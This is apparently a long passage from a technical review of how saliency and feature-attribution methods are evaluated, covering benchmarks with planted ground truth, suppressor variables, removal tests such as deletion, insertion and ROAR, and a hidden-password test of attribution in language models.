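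Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which passed 95 percent accuracy. A faithful map of these should put nearly all of its score inside the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. The best was GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, which on average put 69 percent of the score inside regions that covered 40 percent of the picture. An evenly spread map would put 40 percent there. LIME was the only perturbation-based method in the test. The researchers point out that such methods can hide a watermark but can't easily create one, so they have trouble explaining pictures without a watermark.

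Blurring probably causes a different problem for LIME, which by default hides a superpixel by filling it with the average colour. This removes even more detail than the blur did. If the network recognises positive pictures by their lack of detail near the edges, hiding a blurred superpixel adds to the evidence instead of removing it.

Even with the coin toss, the rest of the picture may still affect the network's score. A bird in the centre could move the score from 0.99 to 0.95 without changing any answers, and a faithful map would assign the bird some importance. Zhou and colleagues accept a small amount of such distraction. Because the network's accuracy is above 95 percent, this distraction can't explain why most maps missed so much of the region.

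They also gradually increased the share $r$ of pictures that keep their original label. Under Shapley's rule, the altered region must get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit in a near-perfect network. This minimum falls from all the credit at $r = 0.5$ to half at $r = 1$, where the species also predicts the label perfectly. GradientSHAP's scores clearly fell in this way for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

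One experiment without the coin toss used object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapted RISE to these networks as D-RISE, which weights each random mask by how closely the best remaining detection matches the original one in position and category.

To test whether D-RISE could reveal a detector's reliance on a misleading cue, Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on pictures in which every fire hydrant and stop sign had a coloured dot at a top corner of its bounding box. On pictures without dots, the detector's average precision fell by 11 percent for hydrants and 13 percent for stop signs, relative to its usual level. The detector had learned to use the dot but could usually detect the objects without it. A saliency map of a hydrant with a dot should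 therefore probably mark both the hydrant and the dot, but nobody knows in what proportions.

Petsiuk and colleagues' best example avoids this uncertainty. They moved the dot to an empty part of a scene, and the detector reported a hydrant there. Since there was no hydrant, the dot is the obvious cause, and D-RISE marked it. In another picture, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. In the caption, they attribute this error to the dot, but in the text they attribute it to the hydrant's bottle-like top, so it is unclear what a faithful map would show, even though they planted the dot themselves. They present these maps as examples and don't score them against a mask, so the maps show that D-RISE can find a planted dot but not how often it does.

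## Is there always one correct saliency map?

When the detector in the last example mistook a hydrant for a bottle, it was unclear what a faithful map should mark, partly because nobody knew how the detector worked. But even when we know exactly how a model works, we can't always say what a faithful map should mark, as a model with just two pixels shows.

### Both pixels or either one

Suppose a picture has two pixels, each either lit or dark, and both are lit. Removing a pixel means making it dark. An AND model outputs 1 only if both pixels are lit, while an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is, so both models output 1 for this picture.

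| Question about one of the pixels | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if only this pixel goes dark? | 1 | 0 |
| How far does the output rise if this pixel lights up in a dark picture? | 0 | 1 |
| What is its Shapley value? | ½ | ½ |

With two pixels, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows, because a pixel is equally likely to be added first or last.

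Each row suits a different purpose. The first row helps if the concern is that dirt on a lens might cover part of the picture, and the second helps if a small sticker could trigger the model. The Shapley value is useful for dividing the output into shares, since the two halves add up to 1, while the drops in the first row add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. But a share of one half doesn't show whether the model could do without the pixel.

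Occlusion with a one-pixel patch gives the first row. KernelSHAP gives the third, and so does LIME if it weights all copies equally. Gradient-based methods disagree in the same way. We can write AND as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. The plain gradient at the lit picture is then 1 for AND and 0 for OR, while Integrated Gradients, starting from a dark picture, gives ½ for both. Two maps of the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong.

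A binary mask would mark both pixels for both models, so a user can't tell from it whether the model needs both pixels or only one. Scoring maps against the mask also penalises accurate ones. Occlusion's map of the OR model is blank, which is correct because neither pixel is indispensable, but it gets a recall of 0.

Lee and colleagues had to choose which attribution to count as correct for the hand-built AND and OR models in their benchmark. The models' features and outputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Lee and colleagues compare each input with whichever reference, all true or all false, gives the opposite output, and divide the change in output equally among the features that differ from the reference. Two true features get 1 each, whether the model is AND or OR. For these models, the result has the same magnitude as the Shapley value measured from that reference. As expected, Shapley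 sampling had an average squared error of only 0.010 on both models, compared with 0.064 for LIME. Lee and colleagues provide no correct attribution for more general logical formulas because they found it too difficult to define a reference.

### When the evidence is something missing

Suppose a model that detects boxes outputs "no box" because no part of the picture contains one. It isn't obvious which pixels a saliency map should mark.

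In the smallest version, the model outputs 1 if both pixels are dark, which is the AND model with dark and light exchanged. Painting either pixel black in a dark picture changes nothing, so occlusion with black patches returns a blank map. Painting either one white lowers the output to 0, so occlusion with white patches gives each pixel a score of 1. Both maps are accurate, because each shows how much the output changes when a pixel is replaced with that particular color.

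In larger pictures, the second answer becomes nearly useless for locating anything. A 4 × 4 pixel box can lie in 61 × 61 = 3,721 positions in a 64 × 64 image, and together these positions cover every pixel. A map that marked everywhere a box could have been would be the same colour all over.

Benchmarks handle missing evidence in very different ways.

| Benchmark | Case | What the known answer marks |
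|---|---|---|
| Tjoa and Guan | picture without a cell | nothing |
| Budding and colleagues | brain without lesions | no answer, because these pictures are not scored |
| Zhou and colleagues | picture without a watermark | the area where the watermark could appear |
| XAI-TRIS, fixed positions | one of two shapes missing | the visible shape and the other shape's empty place |
| Lee and colleagues | feature with the value 0 | nothing |

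Budding and colleagues scored only pictures with lesions, because their measures need both relevant and irrelevant pixels. Some gradient-based methods marked lesions in healthy brains, and a doctor would probably consider these the worst errors, but the healthy brains weren't scored, so the errors didn't affect the results.

In the simplest task of *XAI-TRIS*, pictures in one class have a T near the top left, and pictures in the other have an L near the bottom right. *XAI-TRIS* counts both places as part of the correct answer in every picture, on the grounds that a missing shape is "just as informative" as a visible one. When the shapes can appear anywhere, it counts only the visible shape. The missing shape is still informative in this version, but marking everywhere it might have been would cover most of the picture.

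Lee and colleagues designed a test for this problem. They argue that a feature with a value of 0 should get a non-zero score if it matters to the prediction, as a heart rate of 0 does in medicine. Yet they calculate the known answer by setting the feature to 0, which changes nothing if it is already 0, so the formula in their appendix gives it a score of 0. LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling all had zero error on the hand-built model, but this doesn't show that they can detect meaningful zeros, because the known answer also gives those zeros a score of 0.

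### A feature that contains only noise

Some features help a model even though they contain no information about the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the standard example for linear models in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, build on it. One feature is signal plus noise, and the other is the noise alone:

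$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Here $y$ is the label and $d$ is noise that has nothing to do with it. The best model subtracts the second feature from the first, which leaves exactly the label:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y.$$

Suppose $y$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. A model given only $x_1$ is right 75 percent of the time, because it has to guess whenever signal and noise cancel out. A model given only $x_2$ is right 50 percent of the time, and one given both inputs is always right.

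Age is a suppressor in an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age. Similarly, part of a photograph's background might reveal the lighting, which a network could use to correct the brightness of the object.

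The table compares three ways of scoring the two features when the label is 1. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$ followed by the score of $x_2$.

| Values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Drop when one feature is set to its average of 0 | Shapley values, with missing features filled in from the known ones | Covariance with the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 and −1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |

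In the second row, the drop in output attributes everything to the noise. This is accurate, because $x_1$ is already at its average and resetting it doesn't change the output. The Shapley values in the next column are also nonzero for the noise, even though they are the kind that Chen and colleagues call "true to the data". This is because once we know that $x_1$ is 0, we can work out the label from the noise. Only the covariance is always zero for the noise.

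Wilming and colleagues prove similar results for a more general version in which both features contain normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two features and a correlation of $c$, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and noise three times as strong in the first feature as in the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features wouldn't filter it out. Whenever $c$ isn't zero, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley values generally give the suppressor a non-zero score. This also improves their results on the deletion test, since removing the suppressor makes the model worse. The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

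### Benchmarks that count it as an error

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake to mark a suppressor. They propose what they call the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $j$ a non-zero score $e_j$, the feature must be statistically associated with the label:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

Some researchers argue that people assume there is one correct saliency map whenever they use a map to check a model against expert knowledge, look for new scientific relationships or decide what to change in the world. A doctor who sees age marked on a map may wrongly conclude either that age affects the disease or that the model is faulty because it relies on something irrelevant.

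*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early benchmark for this property. The benchmark has 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appears at the top left and bottom left, and a strong noise pattern appears at the top left and top right. The top-right pixels contain no information about the label, but a linear classifier can use them to remove noise from the signal at the top left. The known region contains only the signal pixels.

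At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME's median AUC levelled off at around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Two methods that shuffle one feature's values across the dataset did no better. SHAP and LRP, a gradient-based method, did moderately well. Some methods, including LRP, gave the noise at the top right much more importance than the clean signal at the bottom left.

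A method called Pattern came close to a perfect score. For a linear model with weights $w$, it multiplies them by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$s = \text{Cov}(x, x)\,w = \text{Cov}(x, f(x)).$$

Pattern succeeds because of how the benchmark defines importance. The known region consists of the pixels that vary with the label, and Pattern measures how each pixel varies with the output of a model that predicts the label almost perfectly. Measuring each pixel's covariance with the label itself would work just as well and require no model. Pattern can also mark a feature that the model ignores. If the data contained an exact copy of the label and the model gave it a weight of zero, Pattern would still mark it. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that Pattern finds features related to the label, but little evidence about whether its maps are faithful to the model.

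*XAI-TRIS* extends the idea to neural networks. It creates suppressors by smoothing the background noise, so that pixels near a shape share noise with pixels inside it. Most of the 16 attribution methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. An edge detector beat nearly all of the methods on the moving shapes and the XOR task with smoothed noise.

Suppressors account for only part of the drop. For the moving shapes, where the drop was clearest, the shape also had a lower weight in the pictures with smoothed noise (0.375) than in those with independent noise (0.575), so the two sets differed in more than the correlation of the noise. The XOR task is a cleaner comparison because the weight was 0.1 with both kinds of noise.

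Newer work tries to avoid marking suppressors in models that aren't linear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* starts with a local linear model, such as LIME's surrogate. Its method, PatternLocal, then measures how the features vary with that surrogate's output in similar training examples. One test has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

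The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a model can find by computing $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The derivative of this product with respect to the noise, $x_3$, is $s_1 - s_2$, so the plain gradient usually marks the noise as important. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the derivatives with respect to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, 2 and 1. LIME and KernelSHAP also marked the noise as important, but PatternLocal gave it almost no importance.

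PatternLocal also did better than the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks of *XAI-TRIS*, though edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed noise. Every method's settings were tuned against known answers, which aren't available for an ordinary network. PatternLocal also needs many training examples with the same feature in the same place. This is realistic for aligned brain scans but not for most photographs.

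### Features that matter only together

In the XOR task, no single shape or pixel is associated with the label, so the statistical association property, taken literally, would require a blank map, even though the network has to use both shapes. It would also rule out marking any of the three features in the PatternLocal example, because each one alone is independent of the label.

*XAI-TRIS* avoids a blank answer by also allowing features that are associated with the label "by construction". But how the experimenter constructed the data may not be recoverable from the data or the model. Consider two ways of generating a dataset, where each coin toss gives 1 or −1:

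- Toss a coin for the label $y$ and another for the noise $d$, then set $x_1 = y\,d$ and $x_2 = d$.
- Toss a coin for $x_1$ and another for $x_2$, then set $y = x_1x_2$.

Both procedures produce the same four combinations of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$, equally often, and the best model in either case multiplies the two features. Only $x_1$ would count as important in the first procedure, where $x_2$ is pure noise, but both features would count in the second. No attribution method could match both answers, because it would receive the same data and the same model.

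Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the line between informative and uninformative features may be unclear in non-linear tasks, because the information can lie in the relationship between features. A possible fix is to count a feature as important if it belongs to a smallest group of features that are informative together. This definition would include both shapes in the XOR task and still exclude the noise in both suppressor examples above. But it would describe the data, and a model might use a different group of features.

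### Should a faithful map mark the noise?

If a faithful map marks the features a model uses, it has to mark the suppressor, $x_2$, however little information $x_2$ carries about the label. The subtraction model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, so its answer can change when $x_2$ does.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) support this view for some purposes. Like Chen and colleagues, they recommend changing features independently of one another when explaining a refused loan, but not when studying the genes behind a drug response.

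Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor in any meaningful sense, because when a model cancels the noise completely, its output is statistically independent of the suppressor. The disagreement arises because people imagine different things changing. Suppose the label is 1 and the noise is −1, so that $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$.

| Change | New $x_1$ | New $x_2$ | Output before | Output after |
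|---|---|---|---|---|
| the noise itself changes to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the feature $x_2$ changes to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The model corrects for a change in the noise, which affects both features, but a change in $x_2$ alone reverses the answer. Changing the noise is a better guide to what would happen if the lighting in a room changed, while changing $x_2$ alone is a better guide to what would happen if someone edited the file or a sensor failed.

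Wilming and colleagues object that real features often can't vary independently, so changing one alone may reveal little about how the model behaves in normal use. The objection is fair for some changes. If both signal and noise are 1, changing only $x_2$ to −1 produces the pair (2, −1), which never occurs in the data. But the change in the table produces (0, 1), an ordinary input whose correct label is −1. The model is therefore correct to change its answer, and a map that assigned no importance to $x_2$ would not help explain why the answer changed.

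Neither side denies that the model depends mathematically on $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues list both features as influential and accept that such a list can help with debugging. They object mainly to reading it as a list of features related to the label. Keeping only the features that appear on both lists, as they suggest, would help with scientific discovery, but it would remove the suppressors that a debugger might need to see.

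Haufe and colleagues take a similar position in the April 2026 version of their paper. They accept that there can be several correct kinds of explanation and want researchers to define the user's question before designing a method. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a hiring model discriminates by sex. If the model gives sex a non-zero weight, it may be using a relationship between sex and job performance, or removing the influence of sex from another feature. The regulator can't tell which from a map that marks sex, but if the map leaves sex out, the regulator may not learn that changing the applicant's recorded sex would change the decision.

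They also mention a developer who wants to remove unused features from a model. The statistical association property would be harmful for this purpose. In the coin-toss version of the subtraction model, a map with that property would leave $x_2$ blank, but deleting $x_2$ and retraining the model would reduce its accuracy from 100 to 75 percent.

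## Do results from proxy models hold for real models?

To find out whether a method that does well on a proxy model also does well on an ordinary trained network, researchers have to score its maps on that network too. They don't know which region the network uses, so they usually rely on removal tests such as the deletion test. Trying these tests on models where the region is known helps show how far to trust them.

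### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes an image's pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the class score after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the result is the average

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

which is roughly the area under the curve of falling scores. Lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits both tests to Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, the designers of RISE.

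Papers run the deletion and insertion tests differently. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies remove every pixel, but some stop after 50, 30 or even 3.6 percent. *Learn to Rank* (2026) runs both tests with black, the mean colour and a blurred copy as replacements, and averages the results.

Deletion and insertion can disagree even if the model never reacts erratically. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which ten are relevant. One model outputs 1 only if all ten are visible, and another outputs 1 if at least one is. The table gives the expected scores when the tests delete or insert one pixel at a time and break ties at random.

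| The map marks | Needs all ten: deletion | Needs all ten: insertion | Needs any one: deletion | Needs any one: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| only five of the ten | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| random pixels | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For the first model, deletion can't distinguish a complete map from one that misses half of the relevant pixels, because removing a single relevant pixel brings the output to 0. Insertion has the same problem for the second model. Anyone who reports only one of the two scores is assuming something about how the model combines evidence.

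### Removing pixels and retraining

Both tests feed the network pictures with holes. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to make the holes familiar:

1. Compute a saliency map for every picture, including the training pictures.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each picture, for example the top 90 percent.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
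4. Measure its accuracy. The further it falls, the better the maps.

Many popular attribution methods did no better in this test than a random choice of pixels. But even a faithful map can fail the test, because the new network doesn't have to use the same features as the old one. For example, the network in AttributionLab told two pictures apart by the objects at their edges and mostly ignored the objects in the centre. A faithful map would mark the edge objects, and ROAR would remove them. The new network would then learn to use the central objects and its accuracy would stay at 100 percent, so the map would fail.

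Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a second problem, with negative attribution scores. Suppose the rest of a picture gives "cat" a class score of 3 and "fox" a class score of 0, and a pointed ear adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "fox". If these are the only two classes, the ear lowers the probability of "cat" from 95 to 88 percent, so it gets a negative attribution score even though it is evidence for a cat. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first and leaves the ear in the picture, where the new network can learn to recognise cats by it.

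Cai and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) on three datasets of small images. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR with 90 percent of the pixels removed. Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When the researchers instead kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of pixels and retrained, so that higher accuracy was better, Integrated Gradients came first every time. Fine-tuning only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, was about 100 times faster than full retraining and again ranked Integrated Gradients first.

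They then measured how much more accurate the network was on images that kept the pixels a method ranked highest than on images that kept those ranked lowest. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but only 3.3 with the transformer SwinT. A variant that adds noise scored about 30 with both. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel out along the path from the reference image to the picture. For the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$, for example, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), although changing either feature alone would change the output.

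Cai and colleagues argue that their version of the test works because Integrated Gradients, the method theory favours, consistently wins. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Integrated Gradients measures importance relative to a reference image and the test fills in removed pixels from the same reference, so both use the same definition of "missing". None of the experiments has a known answer, and none includes a perturbation-based method. Running the new test on a proxy model would be a better check.

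### Do these tests agree with known answers?

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of check on the removal tests that don't involve retraining. Using their hand-built network that counts colours, they ranked attribution methods by F1 against the known answer, then by deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of $N$ pixels and measures how closely each set's total attribution score follows the change in output. They compared the rankings with and without the network's built-in erratic response to unfamiliar colours.

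The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering of the methods and the ordering by known answer.

| Test | Without erratic responses | With erratic responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When responses were erratic, the insertion test's ranking was essentially unrelated to the true one. Insertion is probably affected most because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels. The colours are therefore most unfamiliar in its first steps, where a good map should show its advantage. Deletion starts from the real picture and reaches that state only at the end.

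The correlation for insertion was low even on the well-behaved network. This may not all be error in the test, because F1 penalises faint scores across the background, while insertion uses only the order of the pixels. The correlations are also imprecise because the experiment compared only ten methods. Random orderings of ten methods typically give correlations of about a third, positive or negative, so the fall from 0.61 to 0.47 is weak evidence by itself. The fall to 0.02 is stronger evidence, and the correlations for all three tests moved in the same direction.

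In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used a decision tree as the proxy model. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold and follows a branch based on the result, so anyone can list the pixels it used. They trained one tree on shapes with black backgrounds and another on shapes with varied textures. They then ran four removal tests on the correct maps, expecting perfect scores.

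| Test | What it measures | Perfect score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the change in output | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | the same, removing one part at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | average fall in output as the most important regions disappear | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
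| Infidelity | squared gap between predicted and actual change | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use, but some of these expectations are too strict. Region Perturbation measures a fall in output, and the function the trees learned never exceeds about 0.92, so even the best possible map couldn't reach 1. The correct maps list the right pixels, but by convention they weight each pixel by how much its check helped the tree during training, which may not match how much that pixel affects the output for a particular picture.

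Scores on the two correlation tests fell sharply between the datasets, which is more informative because the maps were made in the same way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-distribution inputs. This explanation fits a decision tree less well than a neural network, since a black pixel just sends the picture down one of the tree's branches. But many of the pixels removed from a black background are already black, so removing them changes nothing, whereas nearly every removal from a texture changes the picture.

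### When the map and the test use the same replacement value

The deletion test favours perturbation-based methods that replace pixels the same way the test does. Occlusion with a one-pixel patch is a simple example. It ranks pixels by how far the output falls when each is set to a replacement value $r$. The first step of the deletion test sets the top-ranked pixel to some value $r'$. If $r' = r$, no other map can do better on that step, because occlusion has already ranked first the pixel that lowers the output most. This is true even if the output falls only because the replacement looks unusual. If $r'$ differs from $r$, another map may do better. Later steps remove several pixels together, so occlusion's advantage there is less certain. Larger patches and random masks make the advantage less certain still.

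The best evidence of how much this matters comes from video games. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five perturbation-based methods on networks that had learned to play four Atari games, using 1,000 screens from each game. These networks, called agents, estimate how many more points they would score, on average, after each possible move.

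Huber and colleagues avoided deletion because it seemed too similar to how these methods make their maps. They used insertion instead, starting from either a black screen or one filled with random colours and restoring about 1.2 percent of the screen at each step. The table gives results for Pac-Man, based on the agent's estimate for its chosen move, and higher scores are better.

| Map | Starting from black | Starting from random colours |
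|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | similar to a random map | 2.98 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Occlusion with black patches scored best of all the methods on the black version but worse than a random map on the other. Grey patches reversed the result. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked with both versions, but no method did well throughout. So switching from deletion to insertion doesn't remove the bias.

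A reason to prefer black for these games is that most of their backgrounds are nearly black, as Huber and colleagues mention. Painting a ghost black therefore more or less deletes it, while random colours resemble nothing in the game. But this argument doesn't extend to ordinary photographs.

The results also depended on which output the test measured. An agent's estimate for a move combines how well the game is going with how much better that move is than the alternatives. Occlusion and RISE did better on the first part, and SARFA, a method designed for such agents, did best on the second. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, though the other methods' maps regularly did. The display is useful for judging how the game is going but not much use for choosing the next move, so both kinds of map may be right about different outputs.

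They also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. This check needs neither a known region nor a replacement value. Most of the methods passed. Noise Sensitivity responded only weakly to a randomised output layer until the researchers changed it to follow the chosen move instead of all moves at once.

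### How much do the details of the test matter?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already given reasons for doubt in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). Borrowing ideas from psychological testing, they ranked the attribution methods separately on each picture and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four gradient-based methods, an edge detector and 10,000 test pictures, and removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture.

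Tomsett and colleagues' measure of agreement is 1 if every picture produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, since one method may work better on frogs and another on trucks. It is more worrying that the ranking changed with how the researchers removed pixels. The maps stayed the same, so these changes must come from the test. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, input × gradient ranked highest if they filled the pixels with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the ranking roughly reversed, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the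 network, was among the best. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those destroys little information.

Rankings of attribution methods may be steadier when the relevant image regions are known. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made mosaics of four ImageNet photographs, two of them from the target class, and measured what share of a map's positive scores fell on those two. Agreement between pictures was 0.71 with ResNet-50, above the usual threshold, but stayed below 0.6 with VGG11. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Tomsett and colleagues, because this study used other methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, and agreement rises when the methods differ more from each other. A steady score also isn't necessarily a good one, since Fresz and colleagues admit that a map of one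 pixel would score perfectly if the pixel were in one of those two photographs.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows the effect of replacement values on a vision transformer trained to distinguish healthy, benign and malignant cases in breast MRI scans. The dataset has 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The study evaluates seven methods based on gradients or on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches of an image. It removes patches in four ways. Three replace a patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations.

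The table gives deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better.

| How patches disappear | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| white | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

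For the best methods, the table hardly supports Poolpol and colleagues' claim that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap places, but the gap between them is never more than 0.01, well within the margin of error. Their lead over a random order does change, from 0.176 for both with attention masking to less than 0.01 when patches are blacked out.

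Black may fail because the first few black patches push the network towards one fixed answer. Its probabilities for the three classes would still add up to 1, so its average confidence in the correct class would be a third whichever patches were hidden. That is close to the random order's score of 0.355, assuming the study recorded confidence in the correct class. The "black" was also far darker than anything in the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, which separates the methods better. But they didn't check that the network responds normally when patches are missing, so attention masking could still rank the methods in the wrong order.

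### Do the rankings carry over?

The most direct test would be to rank the same methods on both synthetic data with known answers and natural data, then compare the rankings. Few studies seem to have done this. AttributionLab checks a trained ImageNet network only with example maps, which don't show whether the methods rank in the same order.

Among the studies above, only Tomsett and colleagues address this question directly, and their report is discouraging. They mention in a footnote that they first tried generating simple pictures with known correct maps. This forced them to use very simple models, and the results "were not indicative" of what they later found with more complex models and data. They give no numbers, so we can't tell whether the ranking of the methods changed or their scores only fell, as they did when Kim and colleagues put photographs behind their shapes.

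Comparing separate studies gives a similar impression. Guided backpropagation came closest to the known answer on textured pictures of shapes. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked it sixth of eight gradient-based methods on natural images. But that study also used removal tests and different networks, so the change of data may not explain the lower ranking.

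Their main finding is that rankings often fail to carry over even between natural datasets. They compared how the eight methods ranked on satellite images, food, everyday objects and scenes, using six convolutional networks.

| What changed | Comparisons with a rank correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| the dataset | 5 of 18 |
| the network | 2 of 18 |
| removing the least instead of the most important pixels first | 0 of 9 |

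Rankings were stable only between different stages of training the same network. ROAD, a more careful way of filling in removed pixels, didn't help in the four cases tested.

If a ranking on food photographs doesn't predict the ranking on satellite images, a ranking on white squares is unlikely to predict both. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) concludes that users should test methods on their own problem rather than rely on general benchmarks. But some of the instability may come from the tests rather than the methods, because Duan and colleagues used removal tests, whose results can change even when the maps stay the same, as the last row of the table shows. Fresz and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their rankings also mostly differed between datasets and their scores don't involve removing anything. However, they assume that the evidence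 for a class lies in the photographs of that class, which has its own weaknesses, especially when two classes look alike.

### A message hidden in a long prompt

Researchers can sometimes test a real model directly, without a proxy, by planting a known answer in its input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind AttributionLab, did this with language models in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. The model couldn't have learned the password in training, so a correct answer shows that it used the sentence. This is better evidence of what a model uses than high accuracy on most synthetic images.

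An attribution method then scores every token (a word or part of a word) for its influence on the answer. The known region consists of the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions at the start. The "hit ratio" is the share of the total score that falls in this region, which is the same measure as soft precision. The table gives hit ratios in percent for the model Mistral-7B.

| Method | How it works | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
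|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | – | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| GradNorm | gradient-based | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP | estimates Shapley values by leaving out tokens | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | fits a linear model to the attention | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | searches for the attention changes that best support the answer | 45.3 | 15.4 |

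The researchers, who designed ABO, describe the other methods' results as a collapse in long prompts. This is fair in absolute terms, since more than 90 percent of the score falls on irrelevant text. But the known region has about 72 tokens in both columns, while the rest of the prompt grows more than tenfold, so the same low scores on irrelevant tokens add up to a much larger total. Per token, AT2 separates relevant from irrelevant text better in the long prompt, where the average relevant token scores 8.2 times as much as the average irrelevant one, compared with 3.3 times in the short prompt. The scoring may also contribute to ABO's lead, because ABO includes a penalty that pushes down the scores of unneeded tokens.

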